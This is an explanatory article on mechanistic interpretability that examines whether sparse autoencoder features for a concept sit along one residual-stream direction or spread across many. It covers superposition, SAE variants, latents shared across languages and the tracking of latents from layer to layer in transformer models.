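# Do sparse autoencoder features concentrate in specific directions of the transformer residual stream, or spread across it?

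## What it means for a feature to be concentrated or spread out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers train on a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes between input and output, to break them into parts a person can understand. Each part, called a feature, has a direction in the space of activations. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's internals to work out what it computes. SAEs appeal to researchers largely because of the hope that a concept, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to one feature and one direction, so that anyone who wants to detect or remove the concept has only one place to look. If the concept is spread over fifty features, a researcher who finds one of them may have found only a small part of the concept.

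But a concept can be concentrated in one sense and spread out in another. Telling these senses apart requires knowing a little about the space the activations lie in and what an SAE does to them.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token. Each layer applies a linear map to the vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back. After $L$ layers the stream is a plain sum,

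$$x_L = x_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L ,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $\Delta_l$ is whatever layer $l$ added. Information that a layer has written stays there until a later layer writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly this kind of clearing up.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special standing. If the stream is rotated along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves the same. So it makes little sense to ask whether a concept sits in one coordinate, and more sense to ask whether it lies along a direction, which may point anywhere.

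The stream also has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer (the part of each block that processes one token position at a time) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

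### Directions that overlap

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each concept is one direction, scaled by how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then a weighted sum,

$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m ,$$

with $z_i$ the strength of concept $i$ and $a_i$ its direction. The number of concepts $m$ may exceed the number of dimensions, in which case some directions must overlap. This is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it in tiny networks that had to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

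When feature directions overlap, reading along one also picks up a little of the others. This interference can be small in high dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover every feature to within a fixed error.

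Their framework also shows that "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous, because the vector that a feature adds to the activation may differ from the vector that best reads it back. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" without interference requires a vector perpendicular to the happy vector. The vector (1, −0.75) works, because its dot product with the cat vector is 1 and its dot product with the happy vector is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This reading vector is about 37 degrees from the vector that "cat" adds, though there is only one cat feature. A probe, which is a simple classifier, is trained on labelled activations to find a reading vector. A probe and an SAE can therefore give widely different directions for a concept even when the concept is not spread out.

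*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and the weak version is nearly impossible to refute. It argues that a claim of linearity is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition of the feature. The definition can determine whether a linear probe finds a clean direction. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

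### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few directions that it picks out of a large learned set. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one learned unit, a latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and the latents left above zero are the ones that "fire". Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually held to length one, is the decoder direction of latent $i$: what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. All the latents together form the dictionary, and their number is its width. Training typically minimises

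$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) ,$$

a reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on using many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The gap between L0 and width is enormous: Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, has widths from about 16,000 to about a million, while an L0 of around 40 is ordinary.

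A case small enough to do by hand has three dimensions and four latents, with decoder directions

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Suppose the encoder uses the same four vectors, with no biases, and the input is x = (3, 4, 1). The products with the four directions are 3, 4, 1 and 5. If every positive value passes, all four latents fire and the reconstruction is 3d₁ + 4d₂ + d₃ + 5d₄ = (6, 8, 1), which is far too long. Now suppose latents 1, 2 and 4 fire only above 4.5 and latent 3 only above 0.5, and the values that pass are unchanged. Then f = (0, 0, 1, 5), and the reconstruction d₃ + 5d₄ = (3, 4, 1) equals x exactly. Two latents fire, so with a penalty of λ for each active latent, the loss is 2λ. Subtracting 4 from latents 1, 2 and 4 would also turn off latents 1 and 2, but it would cut latent 4 from 5 to 1 and make the reconstruction too short.

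The main variants differ in how they choose which latents fire:

- The ReLU SAE, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer transformer, sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the activations.
- The TopK SAE, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest values and drops the rest, which fixes L0 directly.
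- The JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent, as in the worked example, and penalises the number of latents that fire.
- The Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trains nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few latents must rebuild the activation without help from the later ones.

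### A latent is not a feature

In the worked example, 3d₁ + 4d₂ + d₃ also reconstructs x exactly, but its sparsity penalty is 3λ instead of 2λ. Suppose that the model stores "red" along d₁ and "triangle" along d₂, and that later layers use the two properties separately. Training still favors a single "red triangle" latent, d₄, because the penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. The reconstruction is perfect and the code is sparser, but the code wrongly represents the model's two properties as a single feature.

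A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, while a feature is a property that the model itself represents. A latent may or may not match a feature. Early papers used "feature" for both, and Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" for the learned unit to keep the two apart. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network) and leaned towards the last without committing to it. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

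An SAE can score well without revealing any structure in the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible direction, so it could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token and still reveal no structure. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a more worrying result about real dictionaries: SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also warn against treating a dictionary's width as a count of features, since the researcher chooses the width. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, and its makers expect many of them to overlap.

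A concept can turn up in many latents for two reasons. The SAE may have split something that the model represents with one direction, or the model's own representation may have several dimensions, in which case no single latent could have captured it. A list of latents can look the same in both cases.

### Four questions in one

"Is the concept concentrated?" can stand for any of these:

1. Count: does the concept have one latent or many?
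2. Dimension: does it occupy one direction, or a subspace (all the combinations of several independent directions)?
3. Arrangement: do the dictionary's directions as a whole fill the space evenly, or do they cluster?
4. Persistence: does the concept keep its direction from layer to layer?

A dictionary provides only indirect evidence about dimension and persistence, because these are properties of the model, whereas count and arrangement are properties of the dictionary itself.

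The number of SAE latents that represent a feature can differ from the number of dimensions they span. Suppose the model marks French text along a single direction d, with strength z, and an SAE has ten latents for French, one for recipes, one for news, one for poetry and so on. All ten have decoder direction d, so together they span one dimension. If exactly one of them fires on each French token, with activation z, they add z times d to the reconstruction, the same as one general French latent would.

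Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the cosine between two latents' decoder directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) doesn't constrain how often the latents fire together. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same token. By the paper's formula, if the ten French latents carry equal shares of the activity, each has a co-activation score of √(1/10), or about 0.32, with a single general French latent from another dictionary, even though the decoder cosine for each pair is 1.

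Latents with different decoder directions can also produce activations that vary along only one line. If the two latents with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ in the worked example always fire together in the ratio 3 to 4, their joint contribution always points along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Finding the dimension of a concept therefore requires knowing how the latents fire as well as their decoder directions.

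Real dictionaries probably fall between these cases. Bussmann and colleagues observe that when a general punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, the decoder direction of each specific latent still contains the punctuation direction, since a comma is also a punctuation mark. Suppose each specific direction is an equal mix of a shared vector g and a vector unique to that latent, and that g and the unique vectors are all perpendicular to each other. Any two of the latents then have a cosine of 0.5, and ten of them span ten dimensions. Someone who counted those dimensions would conclude that punctuation is very spread out, even though every latent represents it with the same vector g.

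Many latents can share a direction, but each writes along only one line, so a two-dimensional concept needs at least two latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) accounts for this in a model of training, where an SAE assigns a number of latents to each feature and all their decoder directions lie within that feature's subspace. This number depends on how common the feature is and on its shape, so it can far exceed the subspace's dimension.

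How features are arranged relative to each other is a separate question from whether each concept is concentrated. "Cat", "dog" and "horse" could each have one latent and one direction, with those directions bunched together at cosines of 0.8. Each concept would then be concentrated, and the dictionary would be clustered. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found such clusters in a real dictionary, where latents that fire in the same stretches of text tend to have neighbouring directions. The toy models had suggested that features would instead sit as far apart as possible. The clusters don't show whether any given concept has one latent or twenty.

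The additive residual stream allows a concept to keep the same direction across layers but doesn't guarantee it. A middle layer can cancel the concept by writing its negative along the old direction, and write the concept along a new one. SAEs trained on activations before and after that layer would each have one latent for the concept, with one direction, but the two directions could be perpendicular.

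### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed data | Build activations from known directions, train an SAE, compare | Count | Real models may store features differently |
| Labelled data | Find which latents and directions signal a named concept | Count, dimension | Depends on naming the concept well |
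| Geometry of one dictionary | Measure cosines, clusters and overall shape | Arrangement | Describes latents, not features |
| Comparison of dictionaries | Retrain from a new random start or at a new width, then match latents | Count | A match depends on the similarity measure |
| Tracking across layers | Follow a direction or a latent through the stream | Persistence | SAEs at different layers may divide a concept differently |
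| Intervention | Remove or add a direction and watch the output | Count and dimension, as far as they affect behaviour | Shows effects only on the behaviour tested |

A linear probe trained on labelled data can also do poorly on a feature that lies on a single line. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two rare features at opposite ends of the same line. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough, but no linear probe explains more than half the variance of either. A weak probe result can therefore mean that the concept is absent, that it is spread out, or that it lies on one line where a linear probe cannot isolate it.

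Interventions are the most direct test of what the model uses, but their results can differ from what the geometry suggests. The causal similarity of two latents is how alike the output changes are when each is removed. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if everything downstream of the SAE is linear, this equals the latents' co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the downstream map has transformed them. The ten French latents never fire together, so their causal similarity to one another is zero, even though removing any of them takes away the same direction. The downstream map can also send two perpendicular directions to the same change in output, so a concept that looks spread over two dimensions in the residual stream can have a single effect on what the model does.

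## Why a single shared feature might be expected for each concept

The usual reason to expect one feature per concept is economy. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, argue that a model needs fewer parameters to learn a grammatical concept once for all languages than to learn it again for each one. Applied to the residual stream, the argument goes like this:

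1. Later layers read the stream through linear maps, so whatever an early layer writes along a direction is available to all of them.
2. If many later computations need a concept, computing it once and writing it once is cheaper than computing it again for each.
3. During training, every computation that uses the concept also adjusts whatever wrote it, so they all strengthen the same direction.
4. A new wording or a new language only has to write along that direction to get everything the model has built on it.

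The result would be a shared upstream feature, a single representation of the concept that the model computes early and uses in many later computations. The argument is sensible, but it mostly shows that the information should be shared, which doesn't imply that it lies along one direction.

### What sharing saves

Suppose a model has to recognise "small" in five languages, and later layers use the concept in 20 different ways, such as finding its opposite or guessing the size of something. The words look different, so the model needs a recogniser for each language. If each recogniser writes along its own direction, training has to link every recogniser to every use, which takes 100 links. If all five write along one direction, 25 links are enough. A use learned only from English text will then work on Greek text too.

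But a linear reader can manage without this arrangement. Say "small" adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream and the French "petit" adds (0, 1, 0). A later layer that reads with the vector (1, 1, 0) gets 1 from either word, and it needs no more weights than a layer that reads with (1, 0, 0). It does pick up more interference. Its reading vector is √2 times as long, so unrelated features that point in random directions disturb it √2 times as much. With n perpendicular copies the factor is √n, so four copies double the noise. That is a real cost, but a model could bear it. (This applies only to copies that fire in different contexts.)

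Lack of room in the stream isn't much of an obstacle either. Garg and colleagues' bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so storing five copies of each of a million features, with one copy active at a time, would raise it by about 12%. If models do settle on one direction per concept, it is probably because one direction is easier to learn.

### What training favours

*The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) gives a mathematical version of the claim that many uses strengthen one representation. It analyses gated deep linear networks, stacks of linear layers with switches that turn pathways on or off for each task. The network has to learn the same mapping from each of M kinds of input to each of M kinds of output, which makes M² tasks. It can give each input-output pair its own pathway or send several pairs through a shared hidden layer. A hidden layer shared by P tasks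 learns at a speed proportional to P/M², and the layers on either side of it learn at a speed proportional to √P/M².

With M = 10, a hidden layer shared by all 100 tasks has a factor of 1, compared with 1/100 for a pathway that serves one task. Either design could bring the training error to zero, but updates shrink as the remaining error shrinks. Once the shared layer has removed most of the error, the single-task pathways have little error left to learn from. The network then also handles input-output pairs that never appeared together in training.

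The network reliably learns a shared representation only when training covers roughly 40% of the pairs. Sharing also requires small starting weights. A network that starts with large weights still reaches zero training error, but it keeps a different representation for each kind of input. And in the toy problem every pair requires exactly the same mapping, which isn't true of languages. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and that a noun's gender often differs even between related languages.

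Multilingual models also seem to learn in a different order from the toy network. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed the BLOOM models through their published training checkpoints. For 200 word senses, they scored how well each neuron predicted the sense in each language, then correlated the scores between languages. The correlations were weak at step 1,000 and much stronger by step 400,000. By the end of training, they could pick out a concept's neurons from Spanish text, activate them, and get coherent English text about that concept. So separate representations came first and merged later, whereas in the toy network the shared one is ahead from the start. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the merging to limited capacity, which forces the model to compress. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024)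 also found rising overlap between languages in BLOOM, but with severe drops along the way, especially in the smaller models.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which this merging sometimes didn't happen. Models formed separate representations of the same facts in different languages, and so failed to recall in one language what they had learned in another. The separation happened very early in training and depended on how informative the language of a text was and how easily the model could extract that language. This is probably the best counterexample to the economy argument, because the facts were identical and a shared representation would have helped.

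*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for a bilingual English–Persian model, though it is harder to interpret. The researchers removed every mention of certain facts' subjects from the Persian training text, then asked the model about those facts in Persian. Very little knowledge carried over from English. But the model had never seen those subjects mentioned in Persian, so it may have stored the facts in a form that both languages could use but been unable to retrieve them from the Persian names.

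### Latents that fire in many languages

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found the best-known shared latent in their largest dictionary. It fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and this latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary each time. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

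A named bridge is among the easiest concepts to capture with a single latent. Another latent fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it looks like a general "code error" latent. Templeton and colleagues nevertheless suspected that many other latents covered other kinds of errors. They could check fairly well that a latent's concept was present when the latent fired strongly. It was much harder to check that the latent fired whenever the concept was present, which is the check that would reveal other latents for the same concept. If a second latent handled the bridge in some contexts, the first would not fire there, and its strongest activations would still all involve the bridge.

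The dictionary may also have missed copies. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could list all of them.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested sharing more systematically, using grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language and concept, they trained a probe on the residual stream at layer 16, estimated which SAE latents most influenced its output, and kept the top 32. The lists for different languages had up to about 21 latents in common, which is about 50% of the distinct latents on the two lists combined. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

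They then ablated latents (removed their contribution to the activations). In Llama, ablating every latent that appeared on the lists of at least two languages cut the probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%, so a fairly small set of shared latents accounted for most of the drop.

Even so, the result doesn't give one latent per concept, because for most concepts several latents were influential in nearly all the languages. In a translation test, changing a single latent was often enough to turn, say, a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, but for some concepts it often wasn't. The ablation also measured only what the existing probes relied on. A new probe trained on the ablated activations might have found the concept elsewhere.

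The dictionary may exaggerate how much features are shared across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, so a direction that the model uses only for Turkish was unlikely to get a latent. They checked that the reconstructions worked in other languages. By their measure, the Llama dictionary preserved 93% of the model's predictive performance on English and 81% on Chinese. Some of that gap could come from language-specific structure that the dictionary left out.

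### One circuit in three languages

A latent can respond in every language without later layers using it in every language. Tracing the computation is one way to check whether they do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents stand in for the MLP neurons. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. A latent shared across languages therefore doesn't imply a single shared direction.

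The circuits were very similar. Latents for smallness and for oppositeness activated latents for largeness, and language-specific latents then selected "big" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "opposite" latents with "synonym" latents taken from an English prompt, and the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. They had to set the new latents to six times their natural strength, but the strength at which the swap began to work was about the same in all three languages.

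Each box in the circuit diagrams represents one of these concepts and is a group of latents that the researchers assembled by hand. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual boxes, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three diagrams after the researchers removed the minor parts. Many latents seemed to fire just on the words "hot" and "small", and Lindsey and colleagues chose the ones with the most influence on the answer. These results are good evidence for a shared computation, but they are evidence against each concept having a single latent.

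The multilingual "largeness" latents acted more directly on English output words, while French and Chinese depended more on language-specific latents. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual with English as the default output. They caution that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

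To see how general the sharing was, Anthropic compared the latents active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was small at the beginning and end of the model and larger in the middle. Anthropic reported that the overlap was also more than twice that of a smaller model, with the difference most noticeable for languages with different writing systems.

### How far the sharing extends

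Later work supports the finding about depth. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each latent by how evenly it fired across the five languages, from 0 for one language only to 1 for all equally. In 12-layer models, the scores rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end, whether English made up 90% of the training data or 20%. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, so the shared features in the middle layers can't just be English features. A 4-layer model didn't show this pattern, and even in the larger models the circuits for determiners (words like "the") stayed mostly language-specific.

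The finding about size is less certain. The two Claude models fit it, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports somewhat more overlap between languages in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model than in a 1.7-billion-parameter one. But *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compared how models match verbs to their subjects in different languages, found that similarity rose with size in some model families and leveled off or barely changed in others.

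Sharing also depends on how closely related the languages are. *Qwen-Scope* looked for latents that signal toxic text separately in each language. The lists overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones, and much less between distant ones, although latents found in English were still useful in other languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for syntax. Some transfer occurred even between languages with no characters in common, so shared spelling can't explain all of it.

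In Gemma 3 models of three sizes, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found more feature overlap between texts in the same script than between texts in the same language. Feature overlap between texts with the same meaning was well above chance and peaked in the middle of the network.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that a model used almost entirely different units for Hindi, Chinese and other languages when the text was rewritten in Latin letters. The overlap between the two versions was typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap with English was near zero. The separation persisted in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters that understood the rewritten text better.

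Verma and colleagues looked only at units that fire mainly for one language, which excludes a latent for "small" that fires in every language. Their result therefore doesn't count against shared features of that kind, but it does undermine the idea of a single latent for "this text is in Hindi".

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the opposites task in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons in place of a transcoder. The researchers found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language and tens that encode the concept or attribute, but no single neuron that everything depended on. In a different task, about state capitals, they found one highly important neuron that was active on every prompt. Tens of neurons can all write along one direction, so finding many neurons doesn't rule out a shared feature. But the model's own units offer no general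 support for the idea that each concept has one unit.

### Shared parts and separate copies

Much of this evidence is consistent with each version of a concept having a common part and a part of its own. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) proposes a method that assumes this structure, fitting a shared direction for a concept plus a remainder for each setting that is perpendicular to the shared direction. The full directions for two settings can then have a low cosine similarity even though they share a vector, as with the comma and question-mark latents that all contain the punctuation direction.

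Unlearning experiments, which try to make a model forget particular facts, are also consistent with languages sharing some representations. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting a fact in one language often spread partly to others. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separated a shared multilingual subspace from language-specific remainders. Removing the shared subspace caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing one language's remainder mainly affected that language. These subspaces are in the model's weights, so they don't show how many directions a fact takes up in the residual stream.

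The directions for a concept can differ between contexts even within one language. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed the direction that best promotes a concept at a given point in a text, then repeated this in eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the directions for one concept were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, they were closer to each other than to the directions for other concepts, but their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment when applied in another context.

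These numbers are lower than a single shared direction would predict. But the measurement finds the most effective push at each point, which may differ from the vector the model adds when the concept actually occurs. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) offers a milder interpretation of this kind of variation, based on English text, in which a concept's representation changes with context but the relations among its versions stay consistent.

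A model may also compute the same thing twice in a single context. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut to the answer. Economy alone doesn't explain the second route. But training rewards correct predictions, so it can keep a shortcut that makes the answer a little more certain even when another route already produces it.

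Backups like this make it hard to find all of a concept by removing one piece at a time. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studies a model built from units with readable names, and notes that removing one unit can't distinguish several redundant copies from one computation that many units carry out together. The researchers therefore replaced everything a block of units adds to the stream with a simplified version that had a limited number of dimensions. The early layers were largely redundant. At layers 9 and 10, the simplified version needed about 256 dimensions, and groups of 15 to 40 units performed computations that no single unit reproduced. The 256 dimensions cover everything the block contributes, but any one concept within it may need far fewer.

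## Whether a concept keeps its direction from layer to layer

Later layers can use a shared upstream feature only if they can still read it. The residual stream should make this easy, because whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If an early layer writes a concept along some direction and it isn't cancelled, SAEs trained at layers 5 and 20 should both learn that direction. Shi and colleagues cite a case where separate dictionaries represented one persistent feature as a seven-step chain, while a dictionary that spanned the layers represented it with only the first step.

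A concept can become harder to detect even if later layers leave it unchanged, because the residual stream vector gets longer with depth. A component of length 3 is 10% of a vector of length 30 but only 3% of a vector of length 100. In an SAE that rescales its inputs to a standard length, the concept will therefore appear weaker at the later layer.

### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the activations from all of a model's layers to test whether features persist across layers. They treated the vector at each layer as a separate training example, so each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction at every depth. On a single prompt, most of each latent's activity was confined to one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch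 on at some layer and stay on.

To measure how widely a latent's activation is spread across layers, they took its activation at each layer as a share of its total over all layers, and computed the variance of the resulting distribution over layers. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. Its variance is 0 on each token but 9 when the tokens are pooled. If it fired equally at layers 3 to 9 on both tokens, the variance would be 4 whether or not the tokens were pooled.

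Lawson and colleagues studied eight models, including several Pythia models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. When they pooled 10 million tokens, the variance for a single latent averaged 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its pooled variance.

The second result is a little less extreme than it looks. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers and a first ratio of 70%, a latent that stayed on for five layers at a time would still score only about 6%. The averages are therefore consistent with concepts that last a few layers, but not with most latents switching on early and staying on until the end.

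The pooled result also shows that the same latent often fires at quite different depths on different tokens. This counts against the idea that every concept's direction turns steadily with depth, because each latent would then suit only a narrow band of layers. The model may need more layers to compute a concept in some contexts than in others, or it may use one direction for different things at different depths. The variances can't distinguish these two possibilities.

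Latents spread over more layers in larger models, at least when Lawson and colleagues pooled tokens. This fits their finding that activation vectors at neighbouring layers are more alike in larger models. But in the 2024 preprint of the paper, they also report that a wider dictionary on the same model raised the pooled share and lowered the single-token share. Some of the pattern must therefore come from the dictionary.

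Lawson and colleagues also tried correcting for drift with the tuned lens, which has a learned linear map for each layer that translates its activations into the terms of the final layer. They applied these maps before the encoder and reversed them after the decoder, expecting latents to stay active across more layers. On single tokens, latents did spread over somewhat more layers, but when they pooled tokens, the spread fell to between 37% and 41% of the total across the widths they tried. The overall results changed little, so drift that these maps can undo isn't the main reason latents switch off. However, the maps are trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, so they may poorly align concepts that have little to do with the next token.

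### Matching latents between neighbouring layers

Most SAEs cover one layer, so researchers following a concept across layers have to decide which latent in the next layer's SAE represents it. They can compare when the latents fire or compare their decoder directions.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents by their activations, after early results with decoder similarity looked unpromising. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using dictionaries of 24,576 latents. They counted a latent as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some latent at the next layer. More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Some lasted much longer, such as a latent for the word "panic" that had a close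 match at every step through the first six layers.

Some of the new latents looked like combinations of old ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 latents did, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Others looked like specialised versions of old ones. A layer 2 latent for the word "evidence" in any context led to a layer 4 latent for evidence in court.

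This kind of specialisation can make turnover look much higher than it is. Suppose the layer 8 dictionary has one general French latent and the layer 9 dictionary has the ten narrow ones from the earlier example, each correlated at only about 0.3 with the general latent. By the 0.95 criterion, one latent has disappeared and ten have appeared, even if the model's direction for French hasn't changed.

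Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing latents were still in the stream by looking for their directions in the part of the next layer's activation that the next SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of them, and suggest that the features no longer exist at that layer, possibly because they split or merged. However, ten narrow French latents can together reconstruct the French direction perfectly and leave nothing in the error. The check is good evidence that the next SAE didn't simply miss the features, but it doesn't show whether the model dropped them or the SAE divided them differently.

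Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compared weights instead. Their method scales the weights of two Gemma 2 dictionaries by each latent's firing threshold, because residual stream vectors grow longer across layers. It then pairs the latents one to one to minimize the squared differences between their weights. A language model judged whether the written descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. In comparisons starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

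In the early layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, whose L0 varies a lot there (141, 59 and 125 at layers 2, 3 and 4). When they switched to dictionaries with more similar L0, the paired latents predicted the next layer's activations significantly better. This is some of the clearest evidence that a poor match can come from the dictionary and not the model. Varying L0 probably isn't the whole explanation, because L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, while the share of pairs with the same meaning starts to rise only after layer 10.

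One-to-one pairing also can't handle a latent that splits. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped this requirement and asked where each latent comes from. They took a latent's decoder direction at a layer's output and found the most similar direction in three other dictionaries, trained on the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output. This gives four cases:

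- A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on.
- A close match in the stream and in the attention or MLP output suggests that the layer processed an existing feature.
- A close match only in the attention or MLP output suggests a newborn feature.
- No close match leaves the origin unexplained.

In Gemma 2 2B, the first six layers were hard to classify. From layer 16 onwards, a growing share of latents came from the residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. So the late layers added fewer new features, whereas Balcells and colleagues found more turnover there in GPT-2 small. The two studies used different models and different criteria, and a strict correlation threshold will match fewer late-layer latents if they tend to be specialised.

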